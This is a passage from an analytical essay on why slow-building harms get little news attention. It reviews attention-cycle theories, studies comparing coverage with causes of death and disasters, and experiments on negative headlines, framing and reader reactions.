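Many slow harms do not fit Downs's first condition as he worded it, because they spread small losses over almost everybody and there may be no minority that suffers far more than the rest. But he included the condition because most people do not suffer enough from the problem to stay focused on it, and that is even more likely when nobody suffers much in any one year.

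Downs expected interest in the environment to have a longer cycle than most issues, as Claremont Review of Books' *All the Leaves Are Brown* notes. His own conditions suggest one reason, since dirty air and water reach far more than 15% of the population. Later polls fit this expectation. Resources' *Environment an Enduring Concern* reported that the share of Americans who considered air pollution a "very serious" problem rose from 34% in 1973 to 66% in 1976 in Harris surveys. However, the pollsters asked about pollution by name, so the figures measure concern rather than attention.

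In Downs's account, people lose interest because a solution is difficult and would require sacrifices from them, while the problem remains largely unresolved. A fall in attention is therefore not evidence that the early alarm was mistaken. The Claremont Review of Books article also describes people in the cycle coming to recognise that the problem "was exaggerated or misconceived", but none of Downs's five stages includes such a discovery.

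### Competition for limited space

Downs followed one problem through its cycle, and a competing problem appears only towards the end. In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, the sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) built their model around competition between problems. They treated public attention as a scarce resource. Problems, and the people who promote them, compete for it in "public arenas" such as the news media and political institutions. Each arena has a limited carrying capacity, which is the number of problems it can deal with at once.

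Suppose a newspaper has room for twenty national stories, and a report on the river would rank fifteenth on a normal day. In the last week of an election campaign, ten campaign stories also rank above it, so it falls to twenty-fifth and the editor drops it, though the river hasn't changed and readers haven't tired of the subject. News pressure, the amount of other newsworthy material competing for space, is enough to keep the story out.

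This competition produces a steep hierarchy. A few problems become what Hilgartner and Bosk called celebrities, a larger number get some attention, and most get little. Hudson, in *Celebrity status*, quotes a summary in which communities of professionals, activists and interest groups work to keep the middle group alive. Arenas can also reinforce one another. For example, a newspaper investigation may give a senator grounds for a hearing, which gives the newspaper another story. But Hilgartner and Bosk thought a problem needs sustained drama to keep its place, and they expected promoters to redefine problems in successive waves as they tried to win and hold attention. The river's defenders might present its decline as a fishing problem one year and a drinking-water problem five years later.

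A food scare in 2000 shows how competition may affect a promising trigger for public concern. *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (Nisbet and Huge, 2006) describes how the environmentalist Larry Bohlen went looking for StarLink, a genetically modified corn that regulators had approved only as animal feed. He sent Taco Bell shells to a laboratory, which found traces of it. Bohlen then searched a newspaper database for a receptive reporter and took the result to the *Washington Post*. Four days after the *Post* published the story, Kraft recalled the shells nationwide. Other companies later recalled millions of boxes of similar products, and in December reports revealed that the Environmental Protection Agency had known about the contamination as early as 1997.

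The story had a familiar food, a culprit and a possible cover-up. It brought coverage of plant biotechnology to a record level, but that was still modest compared with other science and food stories of the time. Polls found little or no effect on public attention, and regulation changed only incrementally. Nisbet and Huge put this down partly to timing, because the story coincided with a very close presidential election and then the dispute over Florida's votes. It is hard to say how much the election mattered, since editors had also left the story mainly to business and science reporters, who treated it as a matter for industry and regulators. The public never became very interested, so this was not a case of people losing interest because of the cost of a solution.

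Downs therefore disagrees with Hilgartner and Bosk about when a problem loses public attention. In Downs's account, people tire of a problem as they learn what solving it would cost, and then a newer problem replaces it. If Hilgartner and Bosk are right, a problem can lose attention while people are still enthusiastic about solving it, or never get attention at all. It might also get more attention when there is little other news, even if solving it would cost just as much as before.

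### Long calm and sudden change

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones were more interested in what governments do. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they described how policy hardly changes for long periods and then changes a lot in short bursts. They attributed the calm periods partly to policy monopolies, in which a small group controls decisions on a subject and a favourable public image gives outsiders little reason to interfere.

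Nisbet and Huge explain how such a monopoly can keep a subject out of the news. Regulatory agencies mostly hear from industry and scientists, who argue in technical terms, and decisions change little from year to year. Journalists show little interest. Opponents who expect to lose at the agency try to move the decision to Congress or the White House, where more groups can take part and arguments about ethics or social harm have more influence. Coverage increases as the conflict grows. Politicians then adopt a temporary solution and often hand the technical details back to an agency.

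Attention may also fall because reporters leave when the argument moves back to a place where little happens in public, even if readers are neither bored nor discouraged. A slow harm could then grow for years while an agency is formally responsible for it.

Baumgartner and Jones also give reason to be less hopeful about the institutions that public enthusiasm leaves behind. Downs's example was an agency that helped the poor. But Nisbet and Huge, drawing on earlier research, recount that nuclear energy, tobacco and pesticides all began with favourable publicity and institutions that promoted their markets. Opponents broke those arrangements only later, by redefining the subjects in negative terms and moving decisions into more political settings. Public enthusiasm can therefore build institutions that protect the source of a future harm. On this view, how long attention lasts matters less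 than whether it changes who makes the decisions.

Researchers in this tradition argue that governments process information disproportionately, neglecting many signals and then reacting strongly to a few. In *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, Walgrave, Vliegenthart and colleagues (2017) compared news coverage with hearings in the US Congress. They found that an additional story had a stronger effect on congressional attention during a media storm (a sudden, large and sustained surge of coverage) than at other times. If they are right, a hundred stories about the river spread over ten years will probably do less to bring about a hearing than a hundred in one month.

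### Alarm and patrol

In *Making the News* (2013), the political scientist Amber Boydstun explains bursts of coverage by how newsrooms work. She describes an alarm mode, in which journalists rush to a breaking story, and a patrol mode, in which they cover a subject in greater depth and examine its policy implications until the next big item comes along. As a result, a few issues receive most of the coverage and others receive none.

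In an interview, *How Media Shapes Politics* (2022), Boydstun gave a flood as an example of alarm without patrol. Reporters arrive, cover it and leave, though the victims deal with the aftermath for years. By contrast, after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, news organisations kept covering the subject, with stories about the people behind the riot and the inner workings of the Capitol Police. Patrol can also set off an alarm. The *Boston Globe* spent months investigating sexual abuse by Catholic priests, and when it published its findings in 2002, other outlets rushed to cover the story.

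Once a media storm begins, smaller items on the same subject can get into the news. *When it Rains, it Pours* (2023) lists a lower gatekeeping threshold as one of two main mechanisms that researchers have identified behind media storms. An editor who would have rejected a minor report about the river in March may run it in April, because the river has since become a major story. This could help the experts who were alarmed all along, if they have something ready to publish.

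Boydstun and three colleagues have since tried to explain why only some events set off storms. UC Davis's *What Is a Media Storm?* summarises their 2026 book, which says a storm needs a dramatic event or discovery, a political and cultural background that makes it resonate, enough space on the news agenda, and attention from outside the news. The researchers compared pairs of similar cases. Coverage of the climate activist Greta Thunberg peaked at 144 stories in a week in 2019. Coverage of Mari Copeny, who campaigned as a child over contaminated water in Flint, Michigan, peaked at seven in 2016. Both girls gave reporters a person to write about, so that does not seem to be enough to set off a storm. But the figures count stories about the two activists rather than about the climate or Flint's water. The researchers also knew which cases had become storms when they rated the conditions, which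 makes it easier to find a pattern.

Downs thought that people stop paying attention because they have learned how hard the problem is. Boydstun worries instead that when heavy coverage stops, many people will conclude that somebody has taken care of it. A short report that nothing has changed might be news to those people, but the people Downs described already know that the problem remains and need different information.

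Boydstun also says that good reporting exists but often doesn't reach readers, because they don't scroll far enough and see even fewer stories on their phones. Boydstun was replying to an interviewer, Lindsay Morgan, who had pointed out that American life expectancy was falling for the second year in a row and that the story was far down the page in *The New York Times*.

The four accounts are compatible to a large extent, but different observations would favour each of them:

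| Observation | Account it would favour |
|---|---|
| Interest falls as people learn the cost, even when there is little other news | Downs |
| Interest falls when a bigger story breaks, whether or not people know the cost | Hilgartner and Bosk |
| Coverage is brief, but control over the policy changes hands and stays changed | Baumgartner and Jones |
| Coverage lasts only if newsrooms move from the event to regular reporting on the problem | Boydstun |

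In practice, several of these things can happen in the same month, and a graph of article counts will not separate them.

### Getting noticed and staying noticed

Downs says little about how a problem leaves the pre-problem stage, but the news factors partly explain it. A slow harm usually has no date, no surprise and no obvious culprit, so it needs some event or person to supply them. Without one, experts may remain alarmed for decades while the public hears almost nothing. This could apply to a large share of serious problems, since Olson and Rejeski (2018) argue in *Slow Threats and Environmental Policy* that nearly all of the most serious environmental problems are slow threats.

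An example with invented numbers shows how late discovery and fading attention combine. Suppose a harm grows by 3% a year and has a 5% chance each year of producing an event dramatic enough to bring it to public notice. The chance that it is still in the pre-problem stage after twenty years is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and by then it is 1.8 times its original size. If other news crowds out a third of the events, the chance rises to about 51%. If an event does bring the harm to public notice, and attention then halves every six months, one sixty-fourth of that attention is left after three years. If repairing the damage takes fifteen years, the public will be watching closely only at the start.

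The constant 5% is probably unrealistic, because a larger harm can produce a visible crisis in more ways. If the chance rose with the harm, eventual discovery would be more likely, but it would also tend to come when there was more damage to repair.

The trigger can also mislead people about what they have discovered. If they learn about the river from a morning of dead fish, they will probably want officials to find whoever poisoned the water. A prosecutor might manage that within a year, and reporters could naturally end their coverage with a conviction. Readers could reasonably think the matter was closed, although the river's forty-year decline had many other causes and was still going on.

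A burst of attention can still leave a slow harm easier to report. If the government responds by creating an agency that counts the fish every spring, reporters get a scheduled event each year, which is the kind of continuing story that Tuchman found newsrooms liked. Galtung and Ruge's continuity factor also helps, because the river is no longer a new subject. The brief period of enthusiasm may therefore be the best time to pay for regular measurement, since money will be harder to find once people have turned to something else.

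It is less clear whether readers or editors lose interest first. Downs wrote mainly about a public that gets tired of a problem. But if coverage influences what people consider important, as agenda-setting research suggests, then editors who drop a subject may cause part of the decline. Boydstun sees pressure in both directions, because people cannot attend to one thing for long and journalists, knowing this, replace stories on the home page before readers drift away. A newspaper that keeps a reporter on the river will publish stories that few people read if readers lose interest first, but it could hold the public's attention for years longer if editors usually do.

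## Coverage compared with the size of the harm

For some harms, researchers have the independent information that Rosengren thought necessary. Death certificates record causes of death, and disaster databases record how many people a flood or drought killed, so researchers can compare both with the amount of coverage.

### Causes of death

In Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), Hannah Ritchie, Tuna Acisu and Edouard Mathieu compared news coverage of causes of death with how many people die from each. They took the twelve leading causes of death in the United States and added homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism, which get a lot of media attention. Together the fifteen causes accounted for 76% of American deaths in 2023. The researchers used Media Cloud, a searchable database of online news, to count that year's articles about each cause in *The New York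 Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. An article counted only if it used relevant words more than once, which excluded most obituaries and other passing mentions.

Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths but received 7% of the coverage of these fifteen causes. Homicide and terrorism together received more than half. The three outlets have very different politics, but each one's coverage was much closer to the others' than to the death statistics. Fox News wrote a little more about homicide and the *Times* a little more about terrorism.

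Ritchie and her colleagues measured how over-represented a cause was by comparing its share of articles with its share of deaths. Cancer caused 27% of the deaths but took up about 4% of the *Times* articles, so its share of deaths was roughly six and a half times its share of articles. Homicide's share of articles was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was over 18,000 times its share of deaths.

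The figure for terrorism is not very informative. Terrorists killed 16 people in the United States in 2023, about 0.0007% of the deaths in the comparison, and dividing by such a small share produces a huge ratio for almost any amount of coverage. If they had killed 32 people and the number of articles had stayed the same, the ratio would have halved to about 9,000, and if they had killed no one, it would have been undefined.

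The article counts and death counts also cover different events. Acisu (2025) explains in the methods document for *Does the news reflect what we die from?* that the search for terrorism included articles about foreign conflicts, while the death count included only American deaths. In 2023 those articles would have included reports on Hamas's attack on Israel. The search for homicide picked up stories about nonfatal assaults and shootings. But the searches for diseases were broad too, and an article about the price of insulin counted as coverage of diabetes.

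Problems with the crime searches cannot explain the whole gap. With homicide and terrorism left out, heart disease and cancer still make up only about 15% of the remaining *Times* articles, compared with 57% of the remaining deaths. Acisu also repeated the search on more than 200 American news sources, which gave cancer and COVID-19 more coverage than the *Times* and terrorism slightly less, but the overall pattern was similar.

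The results for accidents don't fit well with the idea that journalists simply prefer sudden harm. Accidents, such as car crashes, drownings and house fires, accounted for 7.8% of the deaths and 9.7% of the *Times* articles, which is close to proportional. Car crashes are as sudden as murders, and many heart attacks are sudden too. Murders differ from most crashes in having someone to blame, which fits Galtung and Ruge's factor of reference to persons better than it fits frequency. But a murder may also lead to an arrest, a trial and an appeal, each on a particular date, so frequency could still be part of the explanation.

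Ritchie and her colleagues do not think that coverage should be in proportion to deaths. They write that a newspaper that constantly covered heart disease and kidney failure would be boring and would soon go out of business. Coverage on their own site, whose mission is to cover the world's largest problems, isn't in proportion to the scale of those problems either. Some mismatch is also acceptable because deaths are only one measure of harm, and they leave out the victims' ages and the fear a crime causes among neighbours. Readers may also find news of a danger that appeared this week more useful than another reminder of one they have known about for years.

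They worry that people will mistake what is frequent in the news for what is frequent in life. In 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said there was more crime than the year before, although crime rates fell a lot over the period. However, the link between skewed coverage and skewed beliefs is weaker than it may seem. Becker (2024) describes the psychologist Thorsten Pachur's analysis of three studies on how people judge causes of death. Whether people overestimated or underestimated a risk did not depend on whether the cause was dramatic, and deaths among people they knew had more influence.

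### Whether coverage follows the harm as it grows

Finding out whether journalists notice when a harm gets worse takes more than a snapshot of one year. In a 2025 study, Calvin Isch of the University of Pennsylvania compared monthly deaths from fourteen risks with newspaper coverage from 1999 to 2020. *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*, by Gardiner and Allan, gives the number of articles in the study as 823,406. There was one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every three homicides, and 36 for every death from terrorism.

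Isch reports in *Death in the news* that changes in the number of deaths accounted for only about 2% of the changes in coverage. The figure would probably be low even with conscientious editors, because deaths from most chronic diseases change little from month to month, while a new drug or a celebrity's diagnosis can double the number of articles about cancer in a week. Still, 2% is low enough that readers could not tell from the amount of coverage whether a risk was growing.

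Alzheimer's disease was an exception. It kills slowly, yet its coverage rose along with its death toll over those two decades, which suggests that journalists can increase their coverage of a slow harm as it grows. But two unrelated things can both rise over twenty years, so the coverage may have grown for some other reason.

Isch also read about a hundred articles on each risk to see what remedies they mentioned. Articles about homicide, terrorism and other sensational risks often discussed policies, such as gun laws. Articles about chronic diseases were more neutral in tone and mostly discussed what individuals could do, such as eating better or exercising more. A slow harm can therefore get a fair amount of coverage without becoming a public problem in Downs's sense, because people who regularly read that they should exercise more to avoid heart disease have little reason to demand anything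 from the government.

An earlier study, *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* (Pilar, Eyler and colleagues, 2020), examined underlying causes of death, such as smoking, diet and guns, rather than diseases. It ranked these causes by deaths and by mentions in Media Cloud, and the two rankings were practically unrelated (correlation −0.02). Tobacco caused nearly 16% of American deaths in 2017 but received the least coverage, with about 169,000 mentions a year. Motor vehicles caused less than 1% of deaths and had about 982,000 mentions.

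Poor diet, however, was the cause with the most coverage, at about 1.1 million mentions a year. Bad food does its damage over decades, just as cigarettes do, so slowness cannot be why tobacco got less than a sixth as much coverage. A more likely reason is that new studies, products and advice about diet keep appearing, while by 2017 there was little left to say about whether smoking is dangerous. Some of the articles about diet may also have had little to do with deaths.

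### Competition for airtime

Natural disasters allow a better test than diseases because some are fast and others slow, and researchers can adjust for the number of deaths. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) studied 5,212 disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. They searched an archive of American network television news for stories broadcast from two days before each disaster to forty days after that mentioned both the country and the type of disaster. The networks covered about 10% of the disasters, usually on a single day. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance provided relief for about 20%.

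Eisensee and Strömberg mainly wanted to know whether coverage leads to relief. Comparing coverage with relief can't answer this, because a terrible disaster is likely to get both, whether or not officials watch the news. Politicians may also alert reporters to a disaster they already plan to help with. The researchers needed something that changed the amount of coverage but had nothing to do with how bad the disaster was.

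Coverage of a disaster can depend on what else is in the news that day. In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a month after the Columbine massacre, a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting and not the storm. The storm's victims got no American relief. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, television news covered a storm in India that killed 250 people. Two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, and its victims received relief.

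Two storms are weak evidence, so Eisensee and Strömberg looked for the same pattern across all 5,212 disasters. They used two measures of competing news: whether the Olympic Games were on, and news pressure, which is the number of minutes a typical evening broadcast spent on its first three items, averaged over the forty days after the disaster. On the day of the verdict in O.J. Simpson's murder trial in 1995, the first three items took up an average of sixteen and a half minutes of a half-hour programme. Neither measure was related to how many people the disasters killed or affected, so both work as natural experiments in which the timing of other news determines, almost at random, how much competition each disaster faces for coverage.

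A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to get coverage and 6 points less likely to get relief. An increase of 2.4 minutes in news pressure lowered the chance of coverage by about 4 points and the chance of relief by about 3. These effects are large, since only a tenth of disasters get coverage and a fifth get relief. The researchers calculated that a disaster during the Olympics had to kill three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

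When news pressure is high, about 3.9 fewer disasters in every hundred get coverage and about 2.9 fewer get relief. If the lost coverage is the only reason for the lost relief, then about three quarters of the disasters that lost coverage (2.9 of every 3.9) would have received relief if they had been covered. Using both measures together, Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that coverage raised the chance of relief by around 70 percentage points.

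That estimate applies only to marginal disasters, which the networks cover if there is little other news and otherwise ignore. Coverage makes no difference to a catastrophe that is certain to get help, or to a small landslide that is certain not to. Among disasters in general, those in the news were about 16 percentage points more likely to get relief than those of similar size that weren't. The researchers treat this figure as an upper limit on the average effect of coverage, because some of the difference probably still reflects severity that they could not measure.

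The 70-point estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is 25 points, so the true effect for marginal disasters could plausibly be from about 20 points to nearly 100. A huge story might also distract officials as well as journalists, so some disasters may have lost relief for reasons unrelated to coverage. The Olympics, however, are unlikely to keep an ambassador too busy to declare a disaster. Eisensee and Strömberg also checked for this problem by leaving out the one-third of disasters with the highest news pressure each year. The estimate hardly changed, though it became even less precise.

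These results support Hilgartner and Bosk's idea that problems compete for limited space, at least in a broadcast of fixed length. The storm victims of 1999 lost the competition for coverage before most Americans had heard of them, so nobody could have become tired of their problem or discouraged by the cost of solving it. Eisensee and Strömberg also looked for "disaster fatigue" among journalists and found the opposite, with networks about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had reported one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days.

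People who want coverage of a slow harm could time their announcements for when news pressure is low. An agency that counts the fish in a river can choose when to announce the result, whereas no one can choose when an earthquake happens. In Eisensee and Strömberg's data, news pressure was exceptionally low in May and June and higher in September and November.

### Slow disasters and sudden ones

Eisensee and Strömberg calculated how many people each type of disaster had to kill to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic disaster that killed one person, adjusting for the country, year, month and number of people affected. The study's most famous number is the one for food shortages, 38,920. Their introduction gives a rounded version of this figure for droughts, but the figure for droughts in the detailed results is 2,395.

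| Type of disaster | Chance of US network coverage | Deaths needed to match one volcano death | Average deaths per disaster | Chance of US relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 | 853 | 27% |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 | 1,522 | 21% |
| Fire | 14% | 12 | 19 | 13% |
| Storm | 14% | 280 | 646 | 17% |
| Flood | 9% | 674 | 170 | 22% |
| Landslide | 7% | 882 | 84 | 6% |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 | 249 | 12% |
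| Drought | 4% | 2,395 | 18,657 | 30% |
| Cold wave | 6% | 3,150 | 103 | 1% |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 | 4,293 | 13% |

The number for food shortages is much less exact than it looks. After the adjustments, a volcanic disaster was 64 percentage points more likely to get coverage than a food shortage. Multiplying the deaths by about 2.7 raises the chance of coverage by roughly 6 points, so closing the gap takes between ten and eleven such multiplications, or about 39,000 times as many deaths. A small error in the gap therefore changes the ratio greatly. If the gap were 10 points smaller, which is within one standard error for food shortages, the ratio would be about 7,500, and if it were 10 points larger, about 200,000. The sample also included only 38 food shortages, of which about 3%, or roughly one, received coverage.

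The contrast between droughts and earthquakes is much more solid, because it rests on 326 droughts and 559 earthquakes. The American networks covered 33% of the earthquakes and 4% of the droughts, although the average drought killed about twelve times as many people. Eisensee and Strömberg also found that an African disaster had to kill 45 times as many people as a European one to get the same coverage. This regional bias does not fully explain the gap between droughts and earthquakes, because their comparison of disaster types adjusts for the country.

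Our World in Data's *Not all deaths are equal* (2017) points out that slow disasters, such as droughts, give people time to prevent the worst of the harm. Early coverage could therefore do more good in a drought than in an earthquake, which is over before anyone can report it. But droughts are less likely to get that coverage because they build up slowly.

Slowness does not explain the whole table. A landslide takes minutes and a cold wave usually lasts days or weeks, but both did far worse than earthquakes. The estimate for cold waves is even slightly worse than the one for droughts, although the two are too close to rank with confidence. Both cold waves and droughts offer little to film. Andrew Natsios, the administrator of the US aid agency, made a similar point in 1995, writing that slow disasters offer "fewer spectacular events to report on". If spectacle matters more than speed, a slow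 harm with striking pictures could do better on television than a fast one without them.

### Relief without television

The last column of the table suggests that a government can act on a harm that is not in the news. Droughts received American relief 30% of the time and earthquakes 21%, although the networks hardly covered droughts. At least 26 of every 30 droughts that received relief had no network coverage in the period that Eisensee and Strömberg searched, even if every drought shown on television received relief.

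Officials could find out about these droughts without television. An American ambassador in the affected country could declare a disaster if it was more than the community could handle, the people affected wanted help, and helping was in the US government's interest. None of these conditions depended on heavy news coverage. The government already had an office with money, staff in many countries and a procedure for requesting help, and slow disasters could go through the same procedure as any other.

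These percentages are not adjusted for severity, and the average drought affected about 5.7 million people, compared with 173,000 for the average earthquake. Droughts may therefore have received less relief than their size warranted. Eisensee and Strömberg conclude that television coverage shifts relief towards victims of earthquakes and volcanoes and away from victims of droughts. This could be true even if droughts get relief more often. Among other slow disasters, only 12% of epidemics and 13% of food shortages received relief.

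"Relief" could also be a small sum. Before 2002, a declaration allowed the head of the US mission to spend up to $25,000, and officials then decided whether to send more. The study recorded only whether the relief office had responded, so a token payment counted the same as a large programme. A government may be able to make a small response to a slow harm without public attention but still need a lot of attention to make an expensive one.

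### When the counting starts

*Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters* (Fetzer and Garg, 2025) is a more recent and much larger comparison. It covers 3,769 disasters since 2016 and uses about 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries. For each disaster, Fetzer and Garg measured whether outlets in other countries published more articles than usual about the affected country in the first three days.

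Coverage of a country rose by an average of 7.4% after an earthquake, 2.9% after a technological accident such as a transport crash, 2.1% after a wildfire and 1.3% after a storm. There was no robust rise after droughts, floods or extreme temperatures. Coverage also increased substantially once a disaster had killed more than about twenty people.

A journal version appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. University of Warwick's *Research finds that global media distorts coverage of climate disasters* (2026) repeats the 7.4% figure for earthquakes and the total of 3,769 disasters. University of Bonn's *Droughts and Floods Attract Little Media Attention* (2026) describes the same pattern but counts just over 2,600 disasters, and doesn't explain the difference.

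One objection is that a three-day window is long enough for an earthquake but far too short for a drought. An earthquake does most of its damage in the first minute. A drought may have a recorded start date, but on that day it is only dry weather, and the harvest won't fail for months. Fetzer and Garg also tried a one-day window and one running from seven days before the start to seven days after. They report that the main pattern held, but every window is tied to the start date, so none would include coverage of a drought in its fourth month.

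Later coverage of a drought may even lower the effect that the design measures. For each disaster, Fetzer and Garg's data run from a week before it starts to a week after it ends, and their model compares the first few days with the rest of that period. For example, a drought might last 180 days in a country that foreign outlets normally mention in 100 articles a day. If they notice the drought after 60 days and mention the country in 120 articles a day until the drought ends, it brings 2,400 extra articles. But the average outside the first three days is then about 113, so the method would show coverage falling by about 11% in the first three days.

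The objection is therefore strong for droughts, and the finding that they produce no rise in coverage is weak evidence that journalists ignore them. The objection is weaker for floods, which often do much of their damage within days, but if foreign media neglect floods, slowness can't be the reason. Neither result gives much support to the idea that slowness itself keeps disasters out of the news.

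Eisensee and Strömberg's window of about six weeks is fairer to slow disasters, but the networks still covered only 4% of droughts within it. The window would also miss a report on a famine in its third month. The comparisons of causes of death don't miss later coverage in this way, because they count articles over whole years, including all of 2023 for heart disease. A proper test on disasters would count every story from the first warning to the end of the recovery and include newspapers in the affected country. The University of Bonn notes that droughts generally get media coverage only in the countries they hit, so Kenyan newspapers might cover a drought there heavily for months without affecting Fetzer and Garg's results.

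Even that test would leave out the slowest harms. Both studies took their disasters from the same database, which lists an event if it kills at least ten people, affects at least a hundred, or leads to a state of emergency or a call for international help. A famine can qualify, but hunger that continues year after year may never be recorded as an event. Eisensee and Strömberg cite the economist Amartya Sen's argument that the media draw relief towards famines and away from permanent hunger, because famines are more dramatic. Famines were among the least newsworthy disasters on American television, so if Sen is right, permanent hunger probably gets even less coverage.

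## What experiments on readers show

Ritchie and her colleagues put much of the responsibility on readers when they wrote that a newspaper full of stories about heart disease would soon go out of business. If they are right, editors neglect slow harms because readers do. Counts of articles can't test this, because they record only what journalists chose to publish. In experiments, researchers instead show people different versions of the news at random and compare how they react.

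### Negative headlines

The largest set of experiments comes from Upworthy, an American website that specialised in clickbait. It showed visitors different headlines for the same story to find out which drew more clicks. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) obtained 22,743 of these tests, which Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015. Some varied only the picture, so the researchers analysed 12,448 tests with about 53,700 headlines, which visitors saw 205 million times and clicked on 2.8 million times.

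In a headline of average length, about fifteen words, each additional negative word (such as "wrong", "bad" or "awful") raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes. Visitors clicked on an average headline 1.39% of the time, so one more negative word would bring about 32 extra clicks per 100,000 views.

A preference this weak cannot explain why homicide's share of *New York Times* articles was 43 times its share of deaths, but editors could magnify it. If a website always keeps the headline that wins the test, a slight preference among readers can determine the wording almost every time.

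The competing headlines in each test all belonged to the same story, so the tests are good evidence about wording but not about which stories people prefer. No visitor had to choose between a story about a landslide and one about an eroding hillside, and an editor can put "awful" in a headline about either. Wording also matters in ways unrelated to negativity. In one test, about a girl's reactions to some cartoons, the best headline got 1.10% and the worst 0.66%, although each contained one negative word. The best headline described the writer's feelings as the girl made her choice, while the worst was about what her answers revealed about the world. That fits a preference for people over structures, but it is a single test.

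Words associated with fear slightly reduced clicks, though Robertson and colleagues had predicted that they would attract them. Sad words slightly increased clicks, and angry words had no clear effect. The result for fear counts against using frightening headlines to win attention for a slow harm. It also fits Downs's suspicion that some people push threatening problems out of their minds. But Upworthy called itself a positive outlet, so its visitors may simply not have been looking for frightening stories.

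Robertson and colleagues point out that clicking is private, whereas people share articles partly to look after their reputations, so fear and anger may matter more for sharing. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* finds that people share negative articles more, but the study was not randomized, so those articles may have differed from the positive ones in other ways.

The headline paper combines the work of two teams that, according to LMU Munich's *A new take on an old adage*, submitted separate papers with almost identical results to the same journal in the same week. The agreement suggests that the calculations are sound, but both teams used the Upworthy data, so it doesn't show how readers of other publications behave.

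### Bodily reactions

Stuart Soroka, Patrick Fournier and Lilach Nir gave participants no choice of news stories and measured their physical responses as they watched. These included skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats and is a common sign of arousal. According to the University of Michigan's summary, *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content*, participants on average had higher skin conductance and more variable heart rates during negative stories than during positive ones.

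The study covered 17 countries on six continents, so this tendency is not just an American habit. But in some countries the difference was not statistically significant, which could mean that people there reacted differently or only that too few took part. Individuals varied a great deal, and PsyPost's *negative news evokes stronger psychophysiological reactions than positive news* notes that their differences did not seem to depend much on where they lived. The researchers, whom Warren quotes, thought many people had "rather different or perhaps more mutable preferences". A national broadcaster may still have to aim at the average viewer. A small publication with paying subscribers could do well with readers who aren't average, so it has less excuse to leave out slow change.

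A Dutch team later repeated the experiment with a sample large enough to detect the effect and a plan registered in advance. *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir* calls the evidence that negative news raises skin conductance "suggestive". But participants could report more arousal from positive news when asked how they felt, according to FORRT's summary. The conclusion therefore depends partly on whether researchers rely on skin conductance or self-reports.

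Other researchers draw on the bodily measurements in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a review of research on negativity, which says that stronger physiological responses help explain why negative stories "sustain attention". The experiment can't show that much, because people in the laboratory watched what the researchers gave them and didn't choose when to change the channel.

A strong reaction may not change what people do, either. In one of the experiments in *Negative news exposure does not affect risk or ambiguity aversion*, 229 people watched either a negative or a neutral news video. The average negative mood score rose from 13.4 to 18.9 among those who saw the negative video and hardly changed among the others. Yet the negative video did not make people less willing to take risks, though it might still have affected other behaviour, such as voting or donating.

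### Single cases and general trends

A television report about poverty can follow one family that cannot pay its heating bill, or show how the poverty rate has changed and why. In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar called the first approach episodic framing and the second thematic framing. He tested whether the choice affects whom viewers hold responsible for crime, terrorism, poverty, unemployment and racial inequality.

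*How Citizens Think about National Issues*, an article from the same line of research, reports that people from Suffolk County, New York, filled in a questionnaire, watched videotapes about one of the issues and then filled in a second questionnaire. The questions separated responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for treating it. For example, someone might blame farmers for the loss of fish in the river but expect the government to bring the fish back.

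In the experiments on crime, poverty and unemployment that Springer and Harwood (2023) summarise, viewers of thematic reports tended to blame society, pointing to failed government programmes, the political climate or the economy. When reports on poverty focused on particular poor people, viewers were more likely to hold the poor themselves responsible. So a journalist who features a sympathetic family to make viewers care about poverty may lead some of them to wonder whether the family is to blame.

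In *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, Iyengar (1996) argued that television news systematically relies on episodic reports, and that this hides the connection between national problems and political leaders' actions or inaction, making leaders less accountable.

Focusing on a named person makes a slow harm easier to report and, by Galtung and Ruge's reasoning, more likely to be published, but if Iyengar is right, it also encourages readers to blame individuals. Readers of a story about one farmer whose fertiliser runs into the river may blame the farmer, when a forty-year chart of the fish count might have made them ask what the government had been doing. The chart would probably create more demand for policy if people saw it, but an editor is less likely to run it. Isch's articles about chronic disease had a similar problem, since they mostly discussed what individuals should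 do.

Framing may not fully explain Iyengar's results, because the two kinds of report also contain different information, and viewers may have drawn sensible conclusions from it. Someone who has just learned that poverty is rising across the country has good reason to suspect a national cause, while a film about one unemployed man gives little evidence about the economy. Viewers also answered soon after watching, so it isn't clear whether they would have blamed the same people a month later.

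In a more recent test, Simmons (2019) asked people about a police officer who had shot someone. The episodic version of the story emphasised the officer's excellent record, and the thematic version emphasised racial differences between the police department and the community. Simmons expected the thematic version to increase blame and support for punishment, but the results were inconclusive. Respondents' race and ideology made a significant difference. Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because one version praised the officer and the other gave people a reason to distrust the department. A single story may have little effect when people already have firm opinions on the subject.

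### One child or three million

Many journalists and charities believe that people care more about one named victim than about many anonymous ones. Psychologists call this tendency the identifiable victim effect. In its best-known demonstration, *Sympathy and callousness* (2006), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to the charity Save the Children.

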